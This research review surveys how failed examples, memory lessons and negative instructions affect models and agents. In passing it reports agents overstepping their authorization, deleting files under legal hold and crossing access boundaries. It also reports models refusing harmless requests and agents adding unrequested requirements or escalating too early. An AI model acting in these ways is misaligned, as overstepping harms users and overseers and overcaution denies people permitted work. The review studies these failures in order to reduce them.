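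Adding edited examples to the originals, known as counterfactual data augmentation, can stop a model from relying on coincidences. In the film reviews used by Kaushik and colleagues, for example, genre no longer predicted whether a review was positive, because the same film now appeared with both labels. An older kind of neural network trained only on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of unedited reviews it had not seen, but only 55.7% of edited ones. Training it on both raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%.

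The same mechanism can hide features that do matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The two children are eating something" follows from a sentence about two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false, but so would changing "two" to "three". The original and the "drinking" version both contain "two" but have different labels, so a simple statistical learner trained on that pair gives "two" no weight. Candidate elimination would have left open whether the number mattered.

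Joshi and He prove a version of this result for a linear classifier with some relevant features and some coincidental ones. If people edit all the relevant features, the classifier learns to ignore the coincidental ones. If they edit only some, the classifier can't distinguish the unedited relevant features from the coincidental ones. Under the proof's assumptions, the squared strengths of all the relevant features add to 1. If the edited features make up less than about 0.77 of this total, the classifier does worse than one trained without edited examples.

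They then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on one set of 1,400 examples at a time. Each set of edited examples contained 700 originals and 700 versions with one type of edit. The table shows accuracy on new examples of four types of edit.

| Training examples | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
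| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models did well on the type of edit they had trained on but usually did worse than the baseline on other types. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because this type covers many different changes. When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples at 1,400, accuracy on a different dataset rose.

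Editors can also introduce new coincidences. People often made a sentence false by adding "not", so training on their edits strengthened the model's tendency to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. On a test of this tendency, accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 57.5% after training on ordinary examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

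More recent work uses language models to make the edits. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), few studies have used such edits to fine-tune large language models, so it is uncertain how far the older results apply to these models. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports that when a language model makes only one attempt at an edit, the result often fails to change a classifier's prediction as intended. In the *iFlip* method, the model tries repeatedly and receives feedback, such as which words most influenced the classification. Training on the resulting edits improved accuracy and robustness.

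A small change in wording can change several features at once. In an example from *UNMASK* (2026), one edit to a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal removed four misleading patterns, including a negation and a contrast between absolute words such as "all" and "neither". This was useful because the aim was to remove such patterns. If the aim were to show which feature makes an example forbidden, any of the four could be the reason.

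### Choosing a remedy

The remedies require different things from the person who labels the examples:

| Remedy | What the person supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | An allowed version of the forbidden case | A model may ignore relevant features that stay the same in every pair |
| Stated reason | An explanation of the label | The explanation may be wrong or too general |
| Questions about features | A separate judgment on each feature | Nobody asks about a feature they haven't thought of |
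| Varied negatives | Forbidden cases that fail in different ways | Each new case can have several faults of its own |

Matched pairs are most useful when a failure has already been recorded, because someone can build the pair from a real mistake. *RePair* (2026) does this for search systems. It takes an item the system wrongly returned and edits only the detail that didn't match the request, producing a correct result that is otherwise nearly identical.

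If an edit also changes something irrelevant, a second pair can teach the model to ignore that change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or worsen one quality of an answer at a time. Correcting an answer might also make it longer, so the reward model could learn to prefer longer answers. The method therefore also attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers that question, so the reward model learns that the remaining differences, such as length, don't make an answer better.

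A stated reason is the only remedy in the table that can answer all four questions and also add a feature that the learner lacked. "Don't delete files under a legal hold, even if nobody needs them" specifies which feature makes the act forbidden, at what moment and how generally, and makes clear that the outcome doesn't matter. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a simpler form, in which people highlight the words that justify a label. Highlighting takes less work than rewriting, but they thought it less clear how to train a neural network on it, because the network's features don't correspond neatly to words. Reasons also need checking against cases, since people can misstate their own rules. One participant in the GATE study wrote a rule that excluded an address they later accepted.

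Asking about each feature separately replaces one vague label with several precise ones. Huang and colleagues had their judge repeat each requirement and explain whether the answer met it before giving a verdict. With six requirements, a total score has only seven possible values, while six separate yes-or-no verdicts have 64 possible combinations. The judge can still get any verdict wrong, and it checks only the listed requirements.

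Varied negatives address the main weakness of matched pairs. To teach a model to send documents only to colleagues and only with approval, a company should include some pairs that differ only in the recipient and others that differ only in approval. If every pair differs only in approval, the model may still send approved documents to anyone, even after training on a thousand pairs.

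## Failed attempts in an agent's prompt and memory

Many companies run their agents on models they can't retrain. They can still use past failures by putting them in the model's context, either as examples in the prompt or as lessons from a memory that grows as the agent works.

### From a failed run to a written rule

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, ERL. After each task, ERL gives a language model the record of the run and tells it whether the run succeeded. The model then writes an analysis of the outcome and a guideline for similar situations. One such guideline is to look up meeting invitees' addresses in the contacts app before emailing them. When a new task arrives, another model picks the 20 most relevant guidelines and adds them to the agent's instructions.

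Under ReasoningBank's instructions, reproduced in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), the model must work out why a run failed and write at most three lessons, without names or other task-specific details. In *Ask Only When Needed* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues keep separate collections of lessons from successes, failures and comparisons. The comparisons use pairs of runs that are identical until one consults the memory and the other doesn't. Such a pair starts out as a near miss, but producing one requires returning the environment to the same state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in an office.

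Suppose the office agent sends a public document to an outsider without approval, and the manager marks the run as a failure. A model summarizing the run might write, "Do not send documents to outsiders, because they are not authorized to read them." In fact, only the approval was missing. Candidate elimination would have kept both explanations, whereas the written lesson keeps only the wrong one and presents a guess as an established reason. Each step offers a chance to make this mistake or add to it:

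| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Store the run | The record doesn't show whether the message had approval |
| Compare it with a success | The successful message had approval but also went to a colleague, so the recipient looks like the reason |
| Write a rule | The model bans all messages to outsiders |
| Retrieve the rule | The agent reads the ban before sending an approved message to an outsider, and refuses to send it |

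### What failures and successes each contribute

Allard and colleagues tested ERL on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps. GPT-5-mini collected lessons from 244 tasks and then attempted 76 other tasks three times each. These later tasks used the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments. Search tasks involve finding information, and execution tasks involve taking several actions.

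| Source of the lessons | Search tasks completed | Execution tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 53.6% | 43.1% |
| Failures | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| Successes | 47.6% | 52.1% |
| Both | 60.7% | 51.4% |

Lessons from failures raised the success rate on search tasks by 14.3 percentage points, and lessons from successes raised the rate on execution tasks by 9.0. Allard and colleagues suggest that failures help an agent rule out ineffective searches, while successes preserve sequences of actions that work. But the test was small. The gain on search tasks was 12 more successes in 84 attempts. On execution tasks, lessons from successes led to only three more successes in 144 attempts than lessons from failures did.

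Giving the agent complete recordings of earlier runs didn't help on either kind of task. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) also found that when the memory held condensed runs, successes alone worked best on both models tested. When it held abstract principles, failures alone worked best on one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2. This makes sense if agents tend to imitate recorded runs, including failed ones, but can follow advice drawn from a failure.

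*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) examines more closely what the agent does differently. Its method can draw both kinds of lesson from any run, because a successful run may contain a mistake and a failed one may contain a useful step. GPT-5.5 worked through four series of 200 tasks and updated its lessons after every 20. Each task required it to find and use several tools out of hundreds. The table covers the 720 tasks that came after the first update in each series.

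| Lessons | Required tools found | Relevant calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it use them with fewer mistakes and in fewer turns. Each of the three memories improved the final answers significantly, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. In one task that required ten pieces of information, the agent chose 20% of the right tools without lessons and 80% with either kind. It took ten turns with lessons from failures and five with lessons from successes.

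The lessons from failures mostly worked as a checklist that kept the agent looking for whatever was still missing. An agent can fix an incomplete search by doing more, which is different from refraining from a forbidden action. Both experiments measured how well agents completed tasks, so they don't show whether the same kind of memory would stop an agent from doing something prohibited.

### Lessons that cause new failures

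A lesson can also make an agent fail at something it could already do. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 such failures across five memory systems. The agent had solved each of these tasks three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the failed runs with successful ones and traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed:

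| Problem | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The agent misread or stretched a correct lesson | 45 |
| The lesson was correct but meant for other situations | 41 |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 |

In one case, the agent had a correct lesson that a customer could change the items in a pending order only once. The agent concluded from this that it could change the address several times, although the lesson didn't cover address changes.

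Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, links every lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record. It prompts the agent to check these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. They compared it with a version with the same lessons but no records. On Minecraft crafting tasks and simulated science experiments, both versions did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, and best with the two combined.

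Lessons from failed runs alone were also riskier. With these lessons but without the records, the agent failed 9.3% of the crafting tasks and 9.4% of the science tasks that it had usually solved without memory. The rates were roughly 5% and 8% when the lessons came from both failed and successful runs. When the agent had lessons from failed runs alone, access to the records lowered its failure rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

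The memory did not cause all of these failures. Across all the benchmarks, the agent failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved when it was run again without memory. The half-point improvement on the science tasks is therefore too small to mean much.

In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent without access to the records followed the ban and failed, while the agent with access saw in the record of the successful run that the procedure worked, and completed the task. Across all eight test sets, access to the records raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2 and made each task about 17% more expensive.

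A simpler precaution is to limit when the agent can use a lesson from a failure. *RRM* (2026) treats the explanation of a failed run as a hypothesis that may not generalize. Its method stores lessons from failures separately and applies them under stricter conditions than lessons from successes.

But the reason for a success can be unclear too. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes an agent that learned to place a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training runs, the success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be in the holder. The agent's memory included a warning that the cause was uncertain, but it still included advice to make such adjustments. The agent then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests.

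A lesson in memory doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the mistake. In a 500-task run reported in *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent kept adding lessons but failed 142 tasks. For 115 of these failures, at least one later failure had a similar description and diagnosis. This count doesn't show how many other mistakes the lessons prevented.

### How a deleted mistake can return

Suppose the company discovers the mistaken ban on messages to outsiders and deletes it. By then the agent has followed it for a month, so its log contains only messages to colleagues. A model that looks for patterns in the log may write the same rule again, even though the pattern exists only because the agent was following the rule.

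In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term *error reproduction* for what happens when a mistaken rule influences an agent's later runs and the agent then infers the same mistake from those runs. Deleting the rule doesn't correct the runs it influenced or remove other rules already derived from them.

An alternative called Anti-Persistence keeps the records and outcomes of past runs but no inferred rules. For each new task, the agent can read relevant records directly or use them to write temporary guidance, which it discards afterward. The guidance can describe useful actions, lay out a plan or warn against mistakes made in failed runs. Old errors can still influence the agent through the records, but it can't reuse a faulty rule directly.

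Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, the models completed an average of 59.9% of new tasks with Anti-Persistence. They averaged 53.5% with memories that kept only the records, 49.0% with only inferred rules, and 49.3% with both.

In a more direct comparison, the agent wrote guidance in both versions, but one version stored it for later tasks:

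| Model and tasks | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four cases. With Llama-4-Scout, storing it removed most or all of the benefit of having a memory. These results cover every kind of inferred rule, including plans and descriptions of what worked. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agent chose to write warnings from failures for only 14% to 29% of tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how harmful stored warnings are by themselves.

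The evidence for error reproduction is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, a new rule was more likely to be suspect if it came from runs that had used a suspect rule. But harder tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents fail them more often and may keep retrieving the same rules for them. Stored guidance could also do worse simply because it fits new tasks less well.

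Rules can be useful if they are correct. In another test, on 30 tasks, correct rules raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%. Having GPT-5.5 screen new rules before storage also improved a rules-only memory on the shopping tasks, from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

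A company shouldn't keep its own prohibitions, such as the ban on sending out the payroll, only in guidance that the agent writes afresh for each task, because the agent might one day leave one out. Rules set by people belong in the agent's permanent instructions, though rules the agent has inferred can remain provisional.

### Wrong answers in ordinary prompts

A few-shot prompt includes a few examples of a task before the task itself. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) reports a small experiment that tested Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on prompts pairing people with sports. With four positive examples, the model gave the correct sport an average probability of 0.85. Replacing one example with a negative, such as "Tim does NOT play basketball", lowered this to 0.23, and replacing two lowered it to 0.07.

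Kim's conclusion that prompts should avoid negative examples is more general than the experiment supports. Each negative example replaced a positive one, so some of the drop may come from having fewer positives. The negatives also carried little information, since ruling out basketball leaves every other sport possible.

*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic reasoning problems with GPT-3.5-Turbo. One prompt contained two correctly solved examples similar to the new question. Another contained one correct and one incorrect example, with an instruction to avoid the incorrect one's mistakes. The prompt with the incorrect example did as well as the first on three datasets and worse on the other four, by up to 4.2 percentage points.

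They got better results by using failures only to choose correct examples. For each new question, their method finds a similar one that the model previously got wrong, then shows the model a correctly solved question that resembles the missed one. Replacing one of the two correct examples this way improved accuracy on six of the seven datasets. But two correct examples picked at random did nearly as well, so most of the improvement may not have come from using the failures.

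*No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit on mathematics problems. Showing models wrong answers alongside correct ones worked better than adding more varied questions with correct answers. Leaving out explanations of the mistakes also improved results on average.

How the examples were paired may help explain the different results. Liang and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model had solved them, so their correct and incorrect examples always came from different questions. A mistake is much easier to see when the wrong answer appears next to the correct answer to the same question. In mathematics, a model can often work out from such a pair why the wrong answer is wrong. It can't do this for a company's private rule if the two answers differ in several ways, so an explanation may still be necessary.

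Failed attempts seem more harmful when they are at the problem the model is currently trying to solve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context reduced performance by 10–20%. The models' new attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful check of the earlier attempt removed the effect.

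A model's earlier mistakes can also cause more mistakes later in a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model performed better when its context contained only the most recent steps, although this works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier steps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models have the same problem, but reasoning at length before each answer removed the problem in a simple task of looking up and adding numbers. Such reasoning may not be enough for the harder problems that Cheng and colleagues studied.

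These findings complicate the advice to check lessons against the original runs, because an agent that reads a failed run may repeat the mistake. But if it reads only the lesson, it can't tell whether the lesson is wrong. WikiTrace lets the agent decide when to consult its records. In its three simulated text worlds, the agent opened old runs or their summaries in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. Lee and colleagues found that WikiTrace's advantage over the version without records was larger in the attempts where the agent looked at them, especially when it was searching for a specific fact after something had gone wrong.

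## When forbidden examples prompt the behavior or spread the ban too far

An agent that reads about a failed run may repeat the mistake, and a written ban carries a similar risk. "Do not delete the contracts" puts the idea of deleting contracts into the model's context. Mentioning or showing a behavior, even to forbid it, can make it more likely, an effect called priming. A ban can also cause overextended avoidance, where the model avoids permitted cases because they resemble a forbidden one. Many developers run both risks, since *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that about 31% of the prompts collected from software code contain at least one negative instruction.

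### Naming a forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested priming on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each had a natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured how likely the model was to give that answer, then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that broke the ban |
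|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The ban failed most often for the words the model was most likely to use. It still helped a good deal with those words, because without it the model would have used them at least 80% of the time.

To find out whether naming the word caused the failures, Rana compared the word's probability with and without the ban. The model always picked the most probable next token, and a prompt counted as a failure if the output contained the banned word. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 failures and 13% of the 1,876 successes. That is about 170 failures and 240 successes, so the model usually obeyed even when the ban made the word more likely. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough to keep the word out.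 In the remaining 33%, it made little difference. In most failures, then, the ban suppressed the word too weakly rather than priming the model to use it.

Priming was typical only of the 62 failures in which the banned word's probability started below 20%. In these, the ban raised that probability by an average of 41 percentage points. We should expect some rise, though, because a word that starts so low can hardly become the model's most likely output unless its probability goes up.

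### Where the suppression fails

Rana also looked for where inside the model successes and failures separate. Qwen processes text through 28 layers in sequence, and after each layer one can estimate which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the forbidden word had a high initial probability, its estimated probability stayed near zero through the first 22 layers in both successes and failures. The two groups separated in the last six layers. By the final layer, the ban had cut the word's probability from 93% to 22% in successes, but only from 94% to 86% in failures.

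Each layer of the model has an attention component, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the result. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's score, which the model later converts into a probability, and the feed-forward network raised it. The network raised the score more in failures than in successes (12.4 points against 9.7), and attention lowered it less (0.8 against 1.2).

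These differences could be side effects, so Rana intervened. While the model processed a prompt with the ban, Rana replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the same prompt without the ban. Replacing the state in any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect. In successes, replacing it in the last layer raised the word's probability by 38 points, so the suppression depended on that state. In failures, replacing it in the late layers lowered the probability by up to 15 points, which suggests that the ban had made the word more likely. But Rana drew this sample evenly from the five probability ranges, so it overrepresented the low-probability failures in which priming is typical.

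In 90% of failures and 93% of successes, the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "Do not". This difference in attention therefore can't be what makes a ban fail.

### Forbidden topics in longer text

A model can avoid a word and still write about the subject. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for short descriptions, such as one of an arctic environment, with or without an instruction not to mention a white bear. The title refers to a 1987 psychology experiment in which people tried not to think of one. Without an instruction about the topic, 10% of the descriptions mentioned it. With the ban, none did, but the researchers excluded outputs that named a forbidden topic from their analyses of these prompts, so this result may understate how often the model broke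 the ban.

The texts written under a ban were nevertheless slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden topic than texts written without one, with a difference in similarity of only 0.012. The difference was the same when the ban described the animal as a large white mammal living in arctic regions instead of naming it. Closeness isn't necessarily a fault, since the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning when the ban covered self-harm.

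Ramnauth and Scassellati could also detect the topic in the model's internal states. It was generally easiest to detect when the prompt asked for the topic, somewhat harder when the prompt banned it, and hardest when the prompt didn't mention it. A model may need to represent a topic in order to avoid it, so detecting the topic doesn't show that the ban is failing.

The effect of a ban may also change as text accumulates after it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that a forbidden concept became more accessible right after the ban. This effect was stronger when long or related text followed, while repetition helped the models suppress the concept.

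In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of enforcing a ban, using 194 Italian cards from the board game Taboo. A player describes a word so that others can guess it, but can't use the forbidden words on its card. The researchers either listed the forbidden words in the prompt or blocked the model from producing them. In a third version, tested only on Gemma, they altered the model's internal representations to steer it away from the forbidden concepts. The table shows how many descriptions followed the rules.

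| Model | Words listed in the prompt | Words blocked | Representations altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.2% | 96.4–98.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.0–82.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 97.4% | 87.1–92.3% | Not tested |

When the models didn't know which words were forbidden, only 25% to 34% of their descriptions happened to follow the rules, so any priming from the list was small compared with the list's benefit. Reasoning before answering raised compliance from 72.2% to 97.4%. Blocking didn't reach 100% mainly because the models sometimes said the word they were describing, which the instructions hadn't explicitly forbidden.

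People guessed correctly from 38% of the descriptions when the researchers had blocked the words, 31% when they had altered representations, and 23% when they had listed the words in the prompt. These figures are rough because only eight people took part, with 20 cards each. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given the list becomes overly cautious and leaves out useful information.

### From words to actions

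Rana's test was unusually hard in ways that seldom apply to agents. The forbidden word was the one natural answer, so the model had no good alternative, and it had to respond in a single word without reasoning first. An agent usually has a permitted alternative, such as asking for approval. Its instructions already describe the tools it can use, so a ban on one of them introduces little new.

A test on more recent agents found no sign of frequent priming. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a set of 14 office tasks with a target that the agent couldn't reach within the rules. In one task, an invoice had no contract, so the agent had to suspend it. A tool called "force_code" would have completed the invoice, but the prompt prohibited assistants from using it. No agent used a forbidden tool in 840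 runs. Each combination of conditions had only 56 or 84 runs, so the true violation rate in any one of them could still be up to about 5%. Xu and Wu didn't test a version without the ban, so they couldn't measure the effect of naming the tool by itself.

Coding agents also follow rules less reliably when the rules go against what models do unprompted. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested 12 agents on 256 rules, and every agent scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on such rules than it did overall. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) similarly reports that models followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual behavior, and 9.3 percentage points fewer of those that didn't.

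Prohibitions were no harder for agents to follow than other rules in *Harness-IF*. Agents broke 20.8% of rules that forbade something or set a maximum, and 23.8% of rules that required something or set a minimum. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged most of these results, and a different judge agreed with it only 62% of the time. *MANTRA* (2026) likewise attributes 76% of its agents' failures to missing steps and 20% to forbidden steps. In three of its settings, the most common forbidden step was an overcautious one, passing a request to a human too early.

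An agent can also break a ban because another instruction conflicts with it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been told not to install a particular tool but also had a general instruction to "be resourceful". After someone forwarded it ordinary content that made the general instruction more prominent, the agent went beyond what it was authorized to do. The paper attributes this to the lack of a clear priority between the two instructions. Rewording the ban so that it didn't name the tool would not have resolved the conflict.

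### When a ban covers too much

An agent learns little about what is permitted from clear violations alone. After the office agent's first allowed message, a hundred forbidden ones that lack all three features rule out only the empty list of requirements. A cautious agent will then send only the kind of message it has already seen allowed, even if the company requires nothing but approval. A single permitted message can correct this. If the company allows an approved message that sends a confidential document to a stranger, "approved" is the only list left.

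Language models face the same problem with harmful requests. "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" both contain "shoot", but that word isn't what makes the first one harmful. If the word appears only in requests a model should refuse, the model may treat it as the reason to refuse, a case of attribution ambiguity. A crude filter can make the same kind of mistake. One Taboo card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria". The program that blocked words in advance also blocked anything sharing a beginning with "per" ("for") or "la" ("the"), which removed 2,171 pieces of the model's vocabulary.

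*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models with downloadable parameters. The table gives results for five of them on OR-Bench, a test that includes many harmless requests resembling harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
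| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata refused far more harmless requests than Qwen and also complied with far more harmful ones, so a model doesn't have to refuse many harmless requests to refuse the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused a harmless request for help creating a site with "debatable content" and a focus on free speech.

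Newer commercial models do very well on some of these tests and badly on others. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of test requests to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of requests from XSTest, an older set of harmless look-alikes, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those from the newer FalseReject. They refused 59.7% to 98.4% of requests from collections of harmful ones. Jordan counted partial answers and blocks by a provider's own filters separately from refusals, so the harmful requests that weren't refused didn't necessarily get harmful answers.

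Such tests consist of cases chosen to be difficult, so everyday refusal rates are much lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates of 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% for three models on 100,000 requests from real users. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

### How the reason changes the boundary

The way developers write refusals for training affects how far they spread. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones. They kept the harmful requests the same but varied the responses, using a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of the harm, or both. They then tested each model on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless look-alikes. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

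| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal followed by a reason | 39–41% | 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 44–48% | 2–3% |
| Reason alone | 60–71% | 2–6% |
| Reason alone, rewritten to name the harmful act | 72–80% | 4–5% |

Replacing the stock refusal with a reason made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, but adding a reason to the stock refusal didn't. Kim and Kim conclude that repeating the stock refusal encourages the model to react to superficial features, such as alarming words. After training on the stock refusal with a reason, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how to blow up a balloon and still declined to help blow up a house.

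With Mistral-7B, reasons that named the act raised the share of harmless look-alikes the model answered from about half to 83–85%, but they also raised the share of harmful requests it answered from at most 1% to 6–8%. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much damage a harmful answer could do.

### Phrasing a prohibition

The most common advice is to tell the model what to do. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends replacing "Do not use markdown" with a request for flowing prose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises describing what a good result looks like and which constraints matter.

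An experiment in *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) supports giving explicit instructions. Coding agents had to extend a program whose six existing examples all used a different method from the one the researchers wanted. Without guidance, the agents used the wanted method in none of 60 trials. A code example raised this to 38, and a written rule giving the wanted method priority raised it to 59. The experiment didn't include a rule that only banned the old method, so it doesn't show that telling agents what to do works better than telling them what not to do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* suggests that it does, but didn't test this directly. The similar failure rates for the two kinds of rule in *Harness-IF* suggest that any general advantage is modest.

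Stating the wanted action also can't replace every ban. "Write in prose" covers everything the writer wants, but nobody can list everything an agent may do instead of sending out the payroll. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) therefore recommends giving the target first and keeping prohibitions for hard limits, such as a ban on exposing private data. The sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* often combine a target with a prohibition. One tells the model to write its final answer afresh for the intended reader and not to copy its reasoning. For the office agent, a combined rule might be "Get a manager's approval before you send a document. If you can't get it, save a draft and do not send it."

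There is less evidence for naming a category instead of a word. Rana suggests "Do not mention any cities" in place of "Do not say Paris", but didn't test it. When Ramnauth and Scassellati described the forbidden topic indirectly, the text stayed as close to it as when they named it directly. A category also widens the ban, since "any cities" also rules out London. In Kim and Kim's experiment, explanations that named the harmful act led to fewer mistaken refusals than explanations that called it "such a request". So for a ban on actions, a precise name is probably worth the small risk of priming.

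Better evidence supports giving the reason, although Kim and Kim's main results come from training. They report that giving the reason also helped when they put the examples in a prompt instead of training on them. Anthropic's example is a ban on ellipses, which works better with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can infer from the reason where the ban stops, because ellipses would do no harm in a response that nobody will hear.

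Developers should also review old bans when they change models. Anthropic's guide includes a long instruction against lists and bold text, but warns that such an instruction can suppress structure the content needs on Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting. It also advises softening phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which may otherwise use a tool too often. That advice is about required actions, but models could plausibly apply emphatic bans too broadly as well.

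### Pairing a forbidden case with a permitted one

The message example shows why a close permitted case should help, and Kaushik and colleagues showed with edited film reviews that matched pairs can work in training. Kim and Kim didn't train on matched harmful and harmless requests, so their results don't show how much such pairs would reduce mistaken refusals. Matched pairs that are too similar could also cause trouble in training, since likelihood displacement can make the wanted response less likely. Pairing is compatible with Anthropic's advice on examples in prompts, which is to cover edge cases and vary the examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

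A permitted look-alike can be risky by itself. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), small models worked through queues of ten items. In one kind of task, they deleted files, and the seventh file was under a legal hold. Some agents became more likely to delete it if the third file was a look-alike that they could properly delete. The prompt never stated the rule, so nothing showed the agents where permission ended. A company should show both cases together and state the difference: "You may delete this draft, but not that one, because it is under a legal hold."

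### Checking actions before they happen

Careful wording doesn't prevent all violations, and extra wording can increase them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that written guidelines alone increased several kinds of overstepping by coding agents. Narrower tools, such as one that edits a single function instead of overwriting a whole file, helped, and combining them with guidelines worked best. The paper's explanation is that the guidelines required careful edits that were difficult to make with the agents' general-purpose tools.

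*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a file of written rules on four coding agents. In one part of the test, a program checked access to risky services. One agent tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps there, and the program stopped it every time. Another agent applied the rules file too broadly, adding a requirement the task didn't include, and lost a third of its score on hidden tests.

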